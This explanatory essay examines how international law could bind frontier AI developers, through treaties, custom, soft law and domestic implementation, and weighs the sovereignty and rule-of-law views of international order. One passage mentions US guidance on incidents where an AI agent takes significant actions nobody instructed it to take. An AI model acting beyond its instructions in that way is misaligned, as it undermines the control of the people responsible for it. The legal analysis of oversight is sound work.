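# Binding International Rules for Frontier AI Developers: Predictability, Consent and Enforcement

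## How international law reaches an AI company

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. It governs matters such as borders, trade, the treatment of diplomats and the use of force, and nearly all of its duties fall on states. Companies mostly answer to domestic law, which each country makes for the people and firms within its jurisdiction. Because companies train the most capable AI models, an international rule about AI would usually reach developers indirectly, through domestic law.

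Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, are few. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Their operations can cross borders, since Google runs its DeepMind laboratory from London and any developer can rent a data centre in a country where it employs almost nobody. Even so, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) finds that a small number of firms in a small number of jurisdictions control computing power, cloud services, model development and deployment. According to Chesterman, states keep a good deal of power over markets and chip supplies, but the firms decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. A handful of governments could therefore cover nearly the whole frontier together, but any one of them could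 leave a large gap in coverage by staying out.

### An imagined rule and four states

To make the legal steps easier to follow, suppose a group of states agreed that no training run above 10^26 FLOP may start until a licensed outside evaluator has approved it. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, lists approval before training among the controls that a binding agreement could contain, along with milder ones such as a duty to notify other states before a run begins. In his version, the other states or a treaty body give the approval.

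A FLOP is a floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind that computers perform on numbers with a decimal point. Training a model takes an enormous number of them. For the standard design of language model, a rule of thumb puts the total at

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, comes out at roughly 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to get through that. A hundred thousand such chips would need about twelve days at full speed, and more like a month in practice, because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. The developer chooses both numbers before it starts, so it can work out in advance roughly whether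 the rule applies.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation that triggers a legal rule. Baker supports having a threshold because he considers smaller systems unlikely to pose significant risks, and he expects that states may have to revise the figure as the technology advances.

The rule could involve four states. The developer has its headquarters in State A. State B hosts the data centre where the training run takes place. State C has neither, but the harm occurs there, for example when criminals use the finished model to break into the computer systems of C's hospitals. State D refuses to join the agreement. A country can have more than one of these roles, and the United States is often both A and B, but the roles are worth keeping separate because their legal positions differ.

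### Treaties, custom and soft law

A treaty is the most direct way to adopt the rule. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so under that definition a company cannot be a party.

A state takes on a treaty's obligations by consenting to them, not merely by agreeing on the text. For important agreements, it usually consents through ratification, a formal act confirming to the other states that it accepts the treaty. Signature usually comes earlier. A state that has signed but not ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. Once the treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A treaty creates no obligation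 for an outside state unless that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. If states A, B and C ratify a treaty restricting AI training and state D stays out, the treaty does not stop D from allowing developers to train the restricted models.

The United States signed this convention in 1970 and never ratified it, but treats much of it as customary law. Customary law consists of rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, require separate evidence of the practice and the belief. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old, and habit alone does not establish the belief.

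This makes custom a poor way to establish the imagined rule. Even if every frontier developer hired outside evaluators, no custom would follow, because the conduct of companies is not state practice (at most it helps in assessing what states do). If thirty governments wrote the evaluator requirement into their statutes for purely domestic reasons, there would be state practice, but not the belief that international law requires it. If a custom did emerge, it could bind D without D's signature, which a treaty can't do. But D could remain exempt by objecting clearly and persistently while the rule was forming and continuing to object afterwards.

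Most of what governments have agreed about AI so far is soft law, meaning declarations, codes and pledges that create expectations but no legal obligation. The Recommendation on AI of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, is typical. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) describes it as a political commitment to make best efforts, addressed to governments rather than companies. In the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, states committed themselves to keeping their digital legislation in line with international law but, as Chesterman points out, merely "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. Such texts can matter later, because the International Law Commission accepts resolutions of international organisations as evidence of customary international law, although they cannot create it by themselves.

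### From the treaty to the company

Even after a country ratifies a treaty, an AI developer there may have no legal duty to follow the treaty's rules. Baker sees two ways to create that duty. The treaty can require each party to impose the rules through its own domestic law, or it can place duties on corporations directly. The direct approach is less common and would probably still leave enforcement to states. Imposing the rules through domestic law takes more work in some countries than in others.

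In the United States, it can take an act of Congress before courts must enforce an international obligation, as *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) shows. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled that the United States had failed to inform 51 Mexican nationals of their right under a 1963 treaty to contact their consulate after arrest, and that they were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reviewed. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to the ruling. One of the 51, José Ernesto Medellín, had been sentenced to death for murder by a Texas court. The Texas courts refused his request for review, and the US Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three.

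Nobody in the case disputed that the United States had an international obligation to comply, but the majority held that this did not make the ruling law that an American court could apply. A treaty becomes domestic law in the United States if it is self-executing, meaning it takes effect as federal law on ratification, or if Congress passes a statute to implement it. In the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the majority read this as a promise of future action by the political branches of government. The Charter's remedy for non-compliance supported this reading, because a state with a complaint goes to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Three justices dissented and would have treated the ruling as enforceable without further action.

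The president's memorandum did not help, because turning a treaty of this kind into domestic law is a task for Congress. Congress can also override a treaty provision by later passing a federal statute that conflicts with it.

An American court would very likely treat a clause such as "each party shall prohibit unapproved training runs" as a promise to legislate. Until Congress acted, a US developer could start its run without an evaluator and break no American law. The United States would still be in breach of its obligations to the other parties, who would not have to accept Congress's inaction as an excuse.

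Inside the European Union, the extra step of passing a national law is sometimes unnecessary. Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes an EU regulation binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every member state (European Union, 2012). A directive binds member states to a result but leaves them to write it into national law (EUR-Lex, *EU legal instruments*). The EU chose a regulation for the AI Act, its main law on AI. The act therefore binds companies on the European market directly, and individuals can rely on it in national courts, an effect that Golpayegani and colleagues find in no other instrument of international law.

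An EU regulation differs from a treaty, though, because it is made by institutions that the member states set up by treaty and authorized in advance to make law for firms on their territory. That earlier agreement lets the regulation apply without going through national parliaments. To copy the arrangement worldwide, A and B would have to give a common body the power to make law on AI, which is a much bigger commitment than accepting one rule about training runs.

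### Making the law, judging and enforcing

A country's statute can reach only as far as the country's legal power, which lawyers call jurisdiction. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook on international law in US courts, separates the power to prescribe (to make law for some person or conduct), the power to adjudicate (to subject them to courts) and the power to enforce (to compel compliance or punish noncompliance). The chapter relies on a 1987 American summary of the law, so other countries may draw some of the lines elsewhere. The separation matters a great deal here because a state can easily have the power to make law for an AI developer but lack the other two.

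The power to make law extends furthest. B can regulate the data centre because it stands on B's territory. A can regulate the developer as its own national, including what the developer does abroad. The developer's nationality can be unclear, since the United States sometimes goes by the place of incorporation, sometimes by the principal place of business, and sometimes by both. C has the most contestable claim, which rests on effects. In the American view, a state may make law for conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect on its territory. Domestic law that applies to conduct abroad is called extraterritorial law. All three states could enact the evaluator rule and claim to govern the same training run.

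Courts have narrower jurisdiction. A US court, for example, cannot hear a claim against a multinational company over wrongs that took place entirely overseas unless the company is "essentially at home" where the court sits or the claim itself is linked to that place.

A state can generally enforce its law only within its own territory. Its officers may investigate or arrest people in another state only if that state consents, and its courts cannot seize property abroad to satisfy a judgment, even when they have jurisdiction over the case. If C won a case against the developer under its own law, it might find that the developer owns nothing in C worth seizing. C could then ask the courts of A for help. American courts can enforce a foreign judgment against assets in the United States, but the US Supreme Court noted in Medellín's case that foreign judgments ordering a party to do something,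 or to stop, are not generally enforceable. C might therefore collect some money this way, but it probably could not stop a training run.

That leaves A and B with the practical means of enforcement. B can send inspectors into the data centre and cut off its electricity, while A can fine the company and prosecute its managers. If the developer moves the run to a data centre in D, A can still forbid it because the company keeps A's nationality, but A's inspectors cannot enter D without permission. If the developer then reincorporates and moves its head office to D, A also loses its claim based on nationality.

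### The question

Whether international law can set limits that bind frontier developers wherever they work depends largely on what "bind" means. A binding norm is one that its addressee has a legal duty to follow, whether or not anyone can make it do so. An enforceable norm is a binding norm whose breach others can detect, judge and penalise. For example, the ruling in favour of the 51 Mexicans bound the United States, but Medellín could not enforce it in Texas. The answer also depends on the lawyer, since one who starts from the sovereignty of states will see more freedom in the gaps between treaties than one who starts from the rule of law.

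Predictability concerns whether the developer can know in advance what the rule requires and how officials will apply it, when the meaning of a figure like 10^26 changes from year to year. Consent concerns whether A and B will accept the rule and keep to it, and how much of it remains effective if D refuses. Enforcement concerns whether anyone would detect an unapproved run and could then penalize the developer or the state that allowed it.

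## What binds frontier developers today

Frontier AI developers already have legal duties under domestic law, such as the EU's AI Act and a few US state statutes. They have almost no international duties specific to AI. The main exception is a Council of Europe treaty, which was still not in force in October 2026. The OECD has documented more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, and *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) notes that the vast majority are non-binding.

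Rules between states are often binding without being enforceable. The two ideas are easy to confuse because inside a well-run country they usually go together. Pressure can also work without any law. A company that broke a promise to the White House might lose government contracts, which could hurt it more than a fine, even though breaking the promise would not be illegal.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

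Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed three scales for judging how legal an international commitment is.

Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds those who make it. An unconditional treaty duty scores high, and a declaration that creates no legal duty scores lowest. Treaty duties with an escape phrase such as "as appropriate" fall in between.

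Precision is how clearly the text defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. "No training run above 10^26 FLOP without a licensed evaluator's approval" is fairly precise, but "Promote the reliability of AI systems" is not, because almost any policy could count as compliance.

Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. It is high when a court can issue judgments that bind the parties, low when a committee can only make recommendations, and zero when diplomats only talk to each other.

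A commitment can score high on one scale and low on another, whether the scale measures how binding it is, how precise it is, or how far a court or other third party can rule on violations. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union set binding and very exact limits on missiles, but no court could rule on a violation. Lawyers ordinarily use "hard law" to mean any law that binds, such as a treaty in force, but scholars who work with these scales often reserve it for commitments that score high on all three.

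A rule can score high on obligation, precision and delegation and still be broken, as Medellín's case showed. Obligation determines whether the rule is binding. Precision helps enforcement by making a breach easier to recognise, and delegation helps by giving someone the authority to rule on it, but the penalty has to come from elsewhere.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

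The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights had 21 signatories in October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, but only the EU had ratified it. The Council of Europe's own page on the treaty also lists the EU as the only party. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Since the EU is not a member state, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from states that are. The treaty then takes effect after a waiting period of at least three months. If the fifth ratification had come on 15 December 2026, for example, the treaty would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

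The other signatories are fifteen Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, and five non-members: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. No EU member state has signed separately. Australia and Mexico helped draft the convention but haven't signed it. China cannot sign now because it didn't help draft the convention, which is open only to Council of Europe members, the EU and states that did. Other states can join only after it enters into force, by an invitation that requires the parties' unanimous consent.

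Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). It has the form of a treaty, but so far it works mainly as a signal. Governments that sign can show support for AI rules based on human rights without immediately changing their domestic law. They also take on an interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. This duty is a weak restraint on the United States, because it requires no report or legislation, and it is hard to think of an ordinary training run that would breach it.

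If the convention enters into force, it will cover public authorities and the companies that act on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party declares its choice and may change it at any time. Norway and the EU have chosen to apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply them through the AI Act to companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, so the convention adds little to what those companies already have to do.

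Hoxtell traces this arrangement to the negotiations, which the European Commission and the United States dominated. American officials pushed for a treaty covering only government uses of AI, partly because Congress had not settled how to regulate the companies. The Commission and many EU governments cared more about wide participation than about strict wording. They could accept looser wording because compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty anyway. Civil society groups warned that a text without enforceable rights could end up as a declaration of principles.

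Hoxtell expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit the treaty's effectiveness. "Exemption" is a little too strong for the private-sector clause, since a party that opts for other measures must still address the risks. But the treaty has no test for what counts as an appropriate measure, so a party could do very little and claim to have complied.

Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is outside the treaty. Since the most capable models can help both to break into computer systems and to defend them, a government could claim the national security exemption for much of its developers' work, and the convention gives no outside body the power to overrule it.

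Another problem with the imagined rule on training runs is that the convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would probably cover an evaluation in which an AI system broke into a hospital's records, but probably not a training run that went smoothly, however large.

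Parties must adopt measures that "require, where appropriate, testing" of systems before first use. The text does not specify who should do the testing, what they should look for or what result should stop a release.

Supervision is also weak. Parties report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The conference can recommend an interpretation of the treaty and help with disputes, but it cannot order a state to do anything. Parties that disagree must negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. Each party must also designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance at home. With enough money and legal power, such a body could matter more to a developer than the conference does, though its authority would be limited to its own country.

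### Declarations, talks and proposals

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Its 22 original signatories came from twenty countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). None of the signatories therefore leads a country where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI has its headquarters.

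The leaders want companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", but an appeal cannot make anything mandatory, and they direct this part of it at companies rather than legislatures. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but they do not propose any thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports an interview in which Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

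Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. He told reporters, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that the EU and the US government could hold developers to account now by enforcing European legislation and existing laws against hacking. That would probably be faster, but it helps less where a developer's home state has no such law or does not want to use it.

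Some of the companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which reproduces the text, lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies, the extra company being Japan's Sakana AI.

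The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta also did not sign, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is on either list.

The developers that signed made one fairly concrete commitment, to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Their commitment to support outside evaluation is much looser. It applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could sign without changing anything. All the signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but this requires nothing in countries without such standards. Stanciuc notes that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits.

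The Paris Call is not a treaty, although governments signed it. Companies also signed it, and it has no procedure for ratification or entry into force. Global News describes it as non-binding and quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, who did not object to its content but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk, and their arrangement places no duties on developers. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese government's statement a day later used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". No other country takes part. The two states have jurisdiction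 over nearly every frontier developer, so even a modest understanding between them could cover more of the frontier than the Paris Call does.

Nearly every country has a seat in the UN's process, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who assess evidence without prescribing policy, and its yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other participants. The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the brief and encouraged experts from frontier AI laboratories to engage with the panel. Neither body can make a developer hand over information, but their findings might still help later negotiators agree on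 what a threshold should measure.

In July 2025 China proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. The proposal placed no duty on any state or company. A year later, Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) was still discussing what form such an organisation should take. The post recommends a treaty-based body with binding safety standards and compliance monitoring, a design China did not propose.

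### What the companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework describing which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy the model. As written, the commitments were stricter than most of what governments have signed since, but they were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

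The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a narrower membership. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement. He called the accord "morally binding", which concedes that it is not legally binding. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both this accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta and xAI made their promises only to their own government, and no Chinese developer signed either text.

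US agencies have since added more voluntary guidance. On 16 October, three of them published ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The practices cover training and evaluation, which the Council of Europe's convention mostly leaves out.

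The table shows ratings for each of these instruments on the three scales. The ratings involve some judgement, especially for precision, because most of the texts mix a few specific promises with much vaguer ones.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Low now; fairly high once in force, but only for states | Low: broad principles, with much left to each party | Low: a conference that can only recommend |
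| Call for Control (September 2026) | None: an appeal by political leaders | Low: no named tests or thresholds | None: an institution for UN members to "explore" |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | None: a political declaration | Low to moderate: specific on shutdown, loose on evaluation | Low: outside evaluators "where appropriate" |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | None for developers | Low: no announced rules of conduct | None: the two governments talk directly |
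| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | None for developers | Low: evidence and discussion, no rules | Low: experts assess evidence but apply no rules |
| China's proposed organisation (2025) | None: only a proposal | Low: no agreed standards | None in the proposal itself |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | None: voluntary | Moderate: published thresholds, which each company chooses | None: no outside body rules on compliance |
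| White House accord (September 2026) | None: voluntary | Moderate: names an auditor and a board committee | Low: an auditor and an overseer without legal force behind them |

The Council of Europe's convention is the only entry that would create legal duties if it took effect, and it is among the least precise. The company commitments are more specific, perhaps because companies find it easier to be specific when breaking a promise carries no legal penalty.

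### When a company rewrites its promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

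There is a reasonable case for the change, since a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But Anthropic did not need to persuade anyone of this, because the policy was its own to rewrite. It had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. It is debatable whether the new version keeps that promise, and no court or agency is responsible for deciding.

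A limit is legally binding only if someone outside the company has a say in whether the company may cross it. A contract meets this condition because the other party can claim damages or sometimes insist on performance. A safety policy that a company publishes to the world usually involves no other party who could do either.

A company gives up little by pledging to pause while its models are weak. Once a pause would make it lose customers or fall behind competitors, it has a strong reason to change the pledge. Objections from critics and employees may deter a company that cares about its reputation, but the company still decides how much weight to give them.

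States can get out of their commitments too, but a treaty makes it harder. An amendment to the Council of Europe's convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Once the convention is in force, a party that wants to leave must give notice and remains bound for at least three months, which gives the other parties a short time to respond.

International law can bind a state to a unilateral promise. In the 1974 *Nuclear Tests* cases, the International Court of Justice ruled that France's public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests were legally binding because France had intended them to be. The doctrine concerns declarations by states, so a chief executive who publicly announces a pause in AI development does not create a duty under international law.

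Domestic law also gives some company statements legal consequences. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and that Texas brought a similar case nine days later. Courts have not yet decided these claims. Penalties for deceptive statements can be very large. In an unrelated case that month, a New Mexico court set Meta's penalties at $25 billion, because a jury had decided that Facebook misled people about privacy, among other things. The company plans to appeal.

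Claims like these depend on whether a company misled people. A developer could be in serious legal trouble if it kept a pause pledge on its website while secretly ignoring it, but it would be much harder to sue if it openly withdrew the pledge before starting the training run. Legislators can partly close this gap by requiring companies to follow the safety policies they publish, as California did in 2025, although developers there may still revise those policies.

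## Sovereignty and the rule of law as views of international order

A government that lets its AI developers train whatever they like usually breaks no international rule, but lawyers disagree about what the absence of a rule means. Under the sovereignty-based conception, states are free except where they have agreed to a limit, so the government is exercising its own freedom. Under the rule-of-law conception, states are subject to law in the way that officials are, so a gap in the law gives them no protected freedom, just as a tax office can't invent a new charge because no statute forbids it.

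### The *Lotus* judgment

Discussions of the sovereignty-based conception usually start with the *Lotus* case, which arose from a shipping accident. In August 1926 the *Lotus*, a French steamer, collided with a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish people died. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where the authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a small fine. France argued that Turkey could try him only if a rule of international law permitted it, while Turkey argued that it could try him unless a rule forbade it. The two governments put the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In 1927 the judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

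The court reasoned that the rules of international law come from the free will of independent states. "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed," it concluded. In steps, the argument for the sovereignty-based conception runs like this:

1. States are independent and legally equal, with no authority above them.
2. The rules that bind them come from their own will, which they express in treaties and in generally accepted practice.
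3. A limit on a state therefore exists only if someone can point to a rule that the state has accepted.
4. Where nobody can point to one, the state may act as it likes.

Article 2 of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members, but the Charter also gives five states a permanent seat on the Security Council and a veto. *The Unequal Equality of Sovereigns* (2014) discusses the 2011 armed intervention in Libya, which France, Britain and the United States led and the Council had authorised to protect civilians. The intervention ended in the overthrow of the government, and the Council's definition of "civilian" apparently stretched to rebel forces. A defender of sovereignty can answer that Libya accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN in 1955, and that critics need the principle of equality to explain what was wrong with the intervention. The first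 point is weaker, because Libya can hardly have agreed when it joined to such a broad reading of "civilian".

The second step is hard to apply to rules that some states never accepted. Besson (2011), in *Sovereignty, International Law and Democracy*, points out that many norms no longer trace back to state consent. When South Sudan became independent in 2011, for example, it had to respect the customary immunity of foreign diplomats without having been asked to consent. The standard reply is that a new state accepts the existing rules by claiming the status of a state. This works well enough for diplomatic immunity, but it means that a state can consent to a rule without realizing it.

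People who quote the *Lotus* tend to leave out the court's limit on the freedom in the last two steps, which is that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. One state's freedom can also conflict with another's. France had as good a claim to independence as Turkey did, and a presumption in favour of freedom can't settle whose freedom should prevail. In practice the presumption favours whichever state acts first. With AI, that would usually be the state that hosts a training run, rather than the state whose hospitals later lose their records.

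Defenders answer that states can write a new rule when they dislike a result. After the Lotus judgment of 1927, for example, states agreed treaties that barred countries in Turkey's position from prosecuting over ship collisions. But the first of these treaties came in 1952, 25 years after the judgment, and a frontier model can be out of date within a year.

The *Lotus* reasoning still appears in cases about military technology. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a sovereign state's level of armaments except rules that the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. Ten years later, the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's very survival at stake. Under a strict reading of the *Lotus*, the judges' failure to find a prohibition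 would mean that none existed, but the court did not go that far.

### Binding promises and the *Wimbledon*

By the Permanent Court's reasoning in a case four years before the *Lotus*, a state can accept binding rules on AI without becoming less sovereign. In March 1921, German officials refused to let a British steamship, the *Wimbledon*, carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal, because Germany was neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. The Treaty of Versailles, however, had opened the canal to the ships of all nations at peace with Germany. Germany argued that the treaty could not have taken away its right, as a sovereign state, to act as a neutral. The court ordered Germany to pay damages, and described "the right of entering into international engagements" as "an attribute of State sovereignty".

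In *What Use for Sovereignty Today*, the Finnish international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi cites the *Wimbledon* case and a 1974 arbitration in which the tribunal said that a state must be "sovereign enough to make a binding promise". He argues that members of the European Union can still call themselves sovereign even where their own institutions have given an international organisation almost all their decisions in some area, such as energy policy. By the same reasoning, a state could let an international body approve every large training run on its territory and remain sovereign. Its government might have excellent reasons to refuse such an arrangement, but loss of sovereignty would not be a good legal reason.

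The *Wimbledon* case is a somewhat awkward example because Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing a war, on terms that the winners dictated. The court also accepted that judges may have to read a limit on sovereignty narrowly when its meaning is in doubt, although not against its plain words. Its successor, the International Court of Justice, has moved away from this approach. In 2009, ruling on a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over navigation on the San Juan River, it refused to assume that a treaty provision must be read narrowly merely because it limits sovereignty.

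### The case for sovereignty

In June 2016 China and Russia issued a joint declaration on the promotion of international law, one of the clearest official statements of the sovereignty-based view of international order. They called sovereign equality crucial to stable international relations and said that all states have an equal right to take part in making, interpreting and applying international law. They condemned unilateral sanctions that have no basis in international law, and the application of domestic laws abroad in violation of it. They insisted that every means of settling disputes must rest on consent.

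Less than three weeks later, a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ruled largely for the Philippines in its case against China over the South China Sea. China had ratified the convention, which provides for compulsory arbitration, but it maintained that it had excluded disputes of this kind and called the award void. Russia had annexed Crimea two years before it signed the declaration. The United States had behaved similarly in the Nicaragua case, walking out in 1985 after it lost the argument over the court's jurisdiction. Consent to international rules does little to constrain a state that decides for itself afterwards what it consented to.

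Sovereignty can still be a sound idea even if its sponsors are hypocritical. Besson argues that a state's independence has value because it lets a people govern itself. Peoples disagree and live in very different societies, so they may have good reasons to settle the same question differently. She thinks too much international regulation would leave sovereignty without a purpose. If an office in Geneva decided which models a country's universities could train, the country's voters could not remove the officials whose decisions they thought were wrong.

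Weaker states have further reasons to value sovereignty. Colonial powers often described their rule as a trust held for the benefit of native peoples, so governments with that history may well distrust new guardians. Koskenniemi defends sovereignty partly because it expresses a community's hope of running its own life instead of being a pawn in somebody else's game. A ban on unapproved training runs above 10^26 FLOP, for example, would not constrain most countries today. But if the few states that had already trained such models also controlled the evaluators, the ban could stop everyone else from ever catching up.

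However, sovereignty protects a weak state much better from international rules than from AI models developed by others. State C in the imagined example may also be small and poor, and its freedom to stay out of a treaty does not protect its hospitals from those models.

### Which parts of the rule of law carry over

Inside a country, the rule of law is the ideal that power is exercised under public, general, clear and stable rules that also bind those who hold it. In *An International Rule of Law?* (2008), Chesterman considered how much of this ideal can apply without a world government, and reduced it to three elements. Government must act through law rather than arbitrarily. The law must stand above the government as well as its subjects, with independent courts to apply it. The law must also apply to everyone equally.

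A government imposes domestic law on its subjects, while international law operates between states that are formally equal. Chesterman therefore argued that the rule of law can apply internationally if people treat it as a means to useful ends, such as limiting arbitrary power, rather than as a status that a legal system either has or lacks.

The ban on arbitrary power seems the easiest of the three to apply internationally. A treaty body that licensed AI evaluators could publish its criteria and give reasons for its decisions without a world government behind it. Putting law above the government is harder, because states can usually choose whether to face an international court. Equality before the law fits even more awkwardly, because states have different duties depending on which treaties they have ratified. The evaluator rule would therefore apply to state A and not to state D, however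 fairly the judges treated them both.

Chesterman also noticed that people use "international rule of law" to mean different things. It can mean applying the ideal of the rule of law to relations between states, ranking international law above national law, or having global rules that govern individuals directly. The imagined rule requires only the first, since A and B can impose it on developers through their own statutes.

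### Waldron's argument

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a bolder claim. He first set it out in an article, *The Rule of International Law* (Waldron, 2006), and then at greater length in *Are Sovereigns Entitled to the Benefit of the International Rule of Law?* (Waldron, 2009), a working paper whose final version appeared in 2011. He objects to thinking of states in international law as if they were citizens in domestic law.

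Waldron's first premise is that if no law covers what a citizen wants to do, she may do it, and her lawyer may look for loopholes on her behalf. She has no duty to want more law than there is, because on most accounts the rule of law is meant to give individuals a predictable environment in which to plan their lives. Waldron accepts that people also live under vague standards, such as the duty to take reasonable care, and admits in a footnote that he is exaggerating a little for effect. His argument needs only the milder claim that respect for individual freedom is part of the basis for the rule of law.

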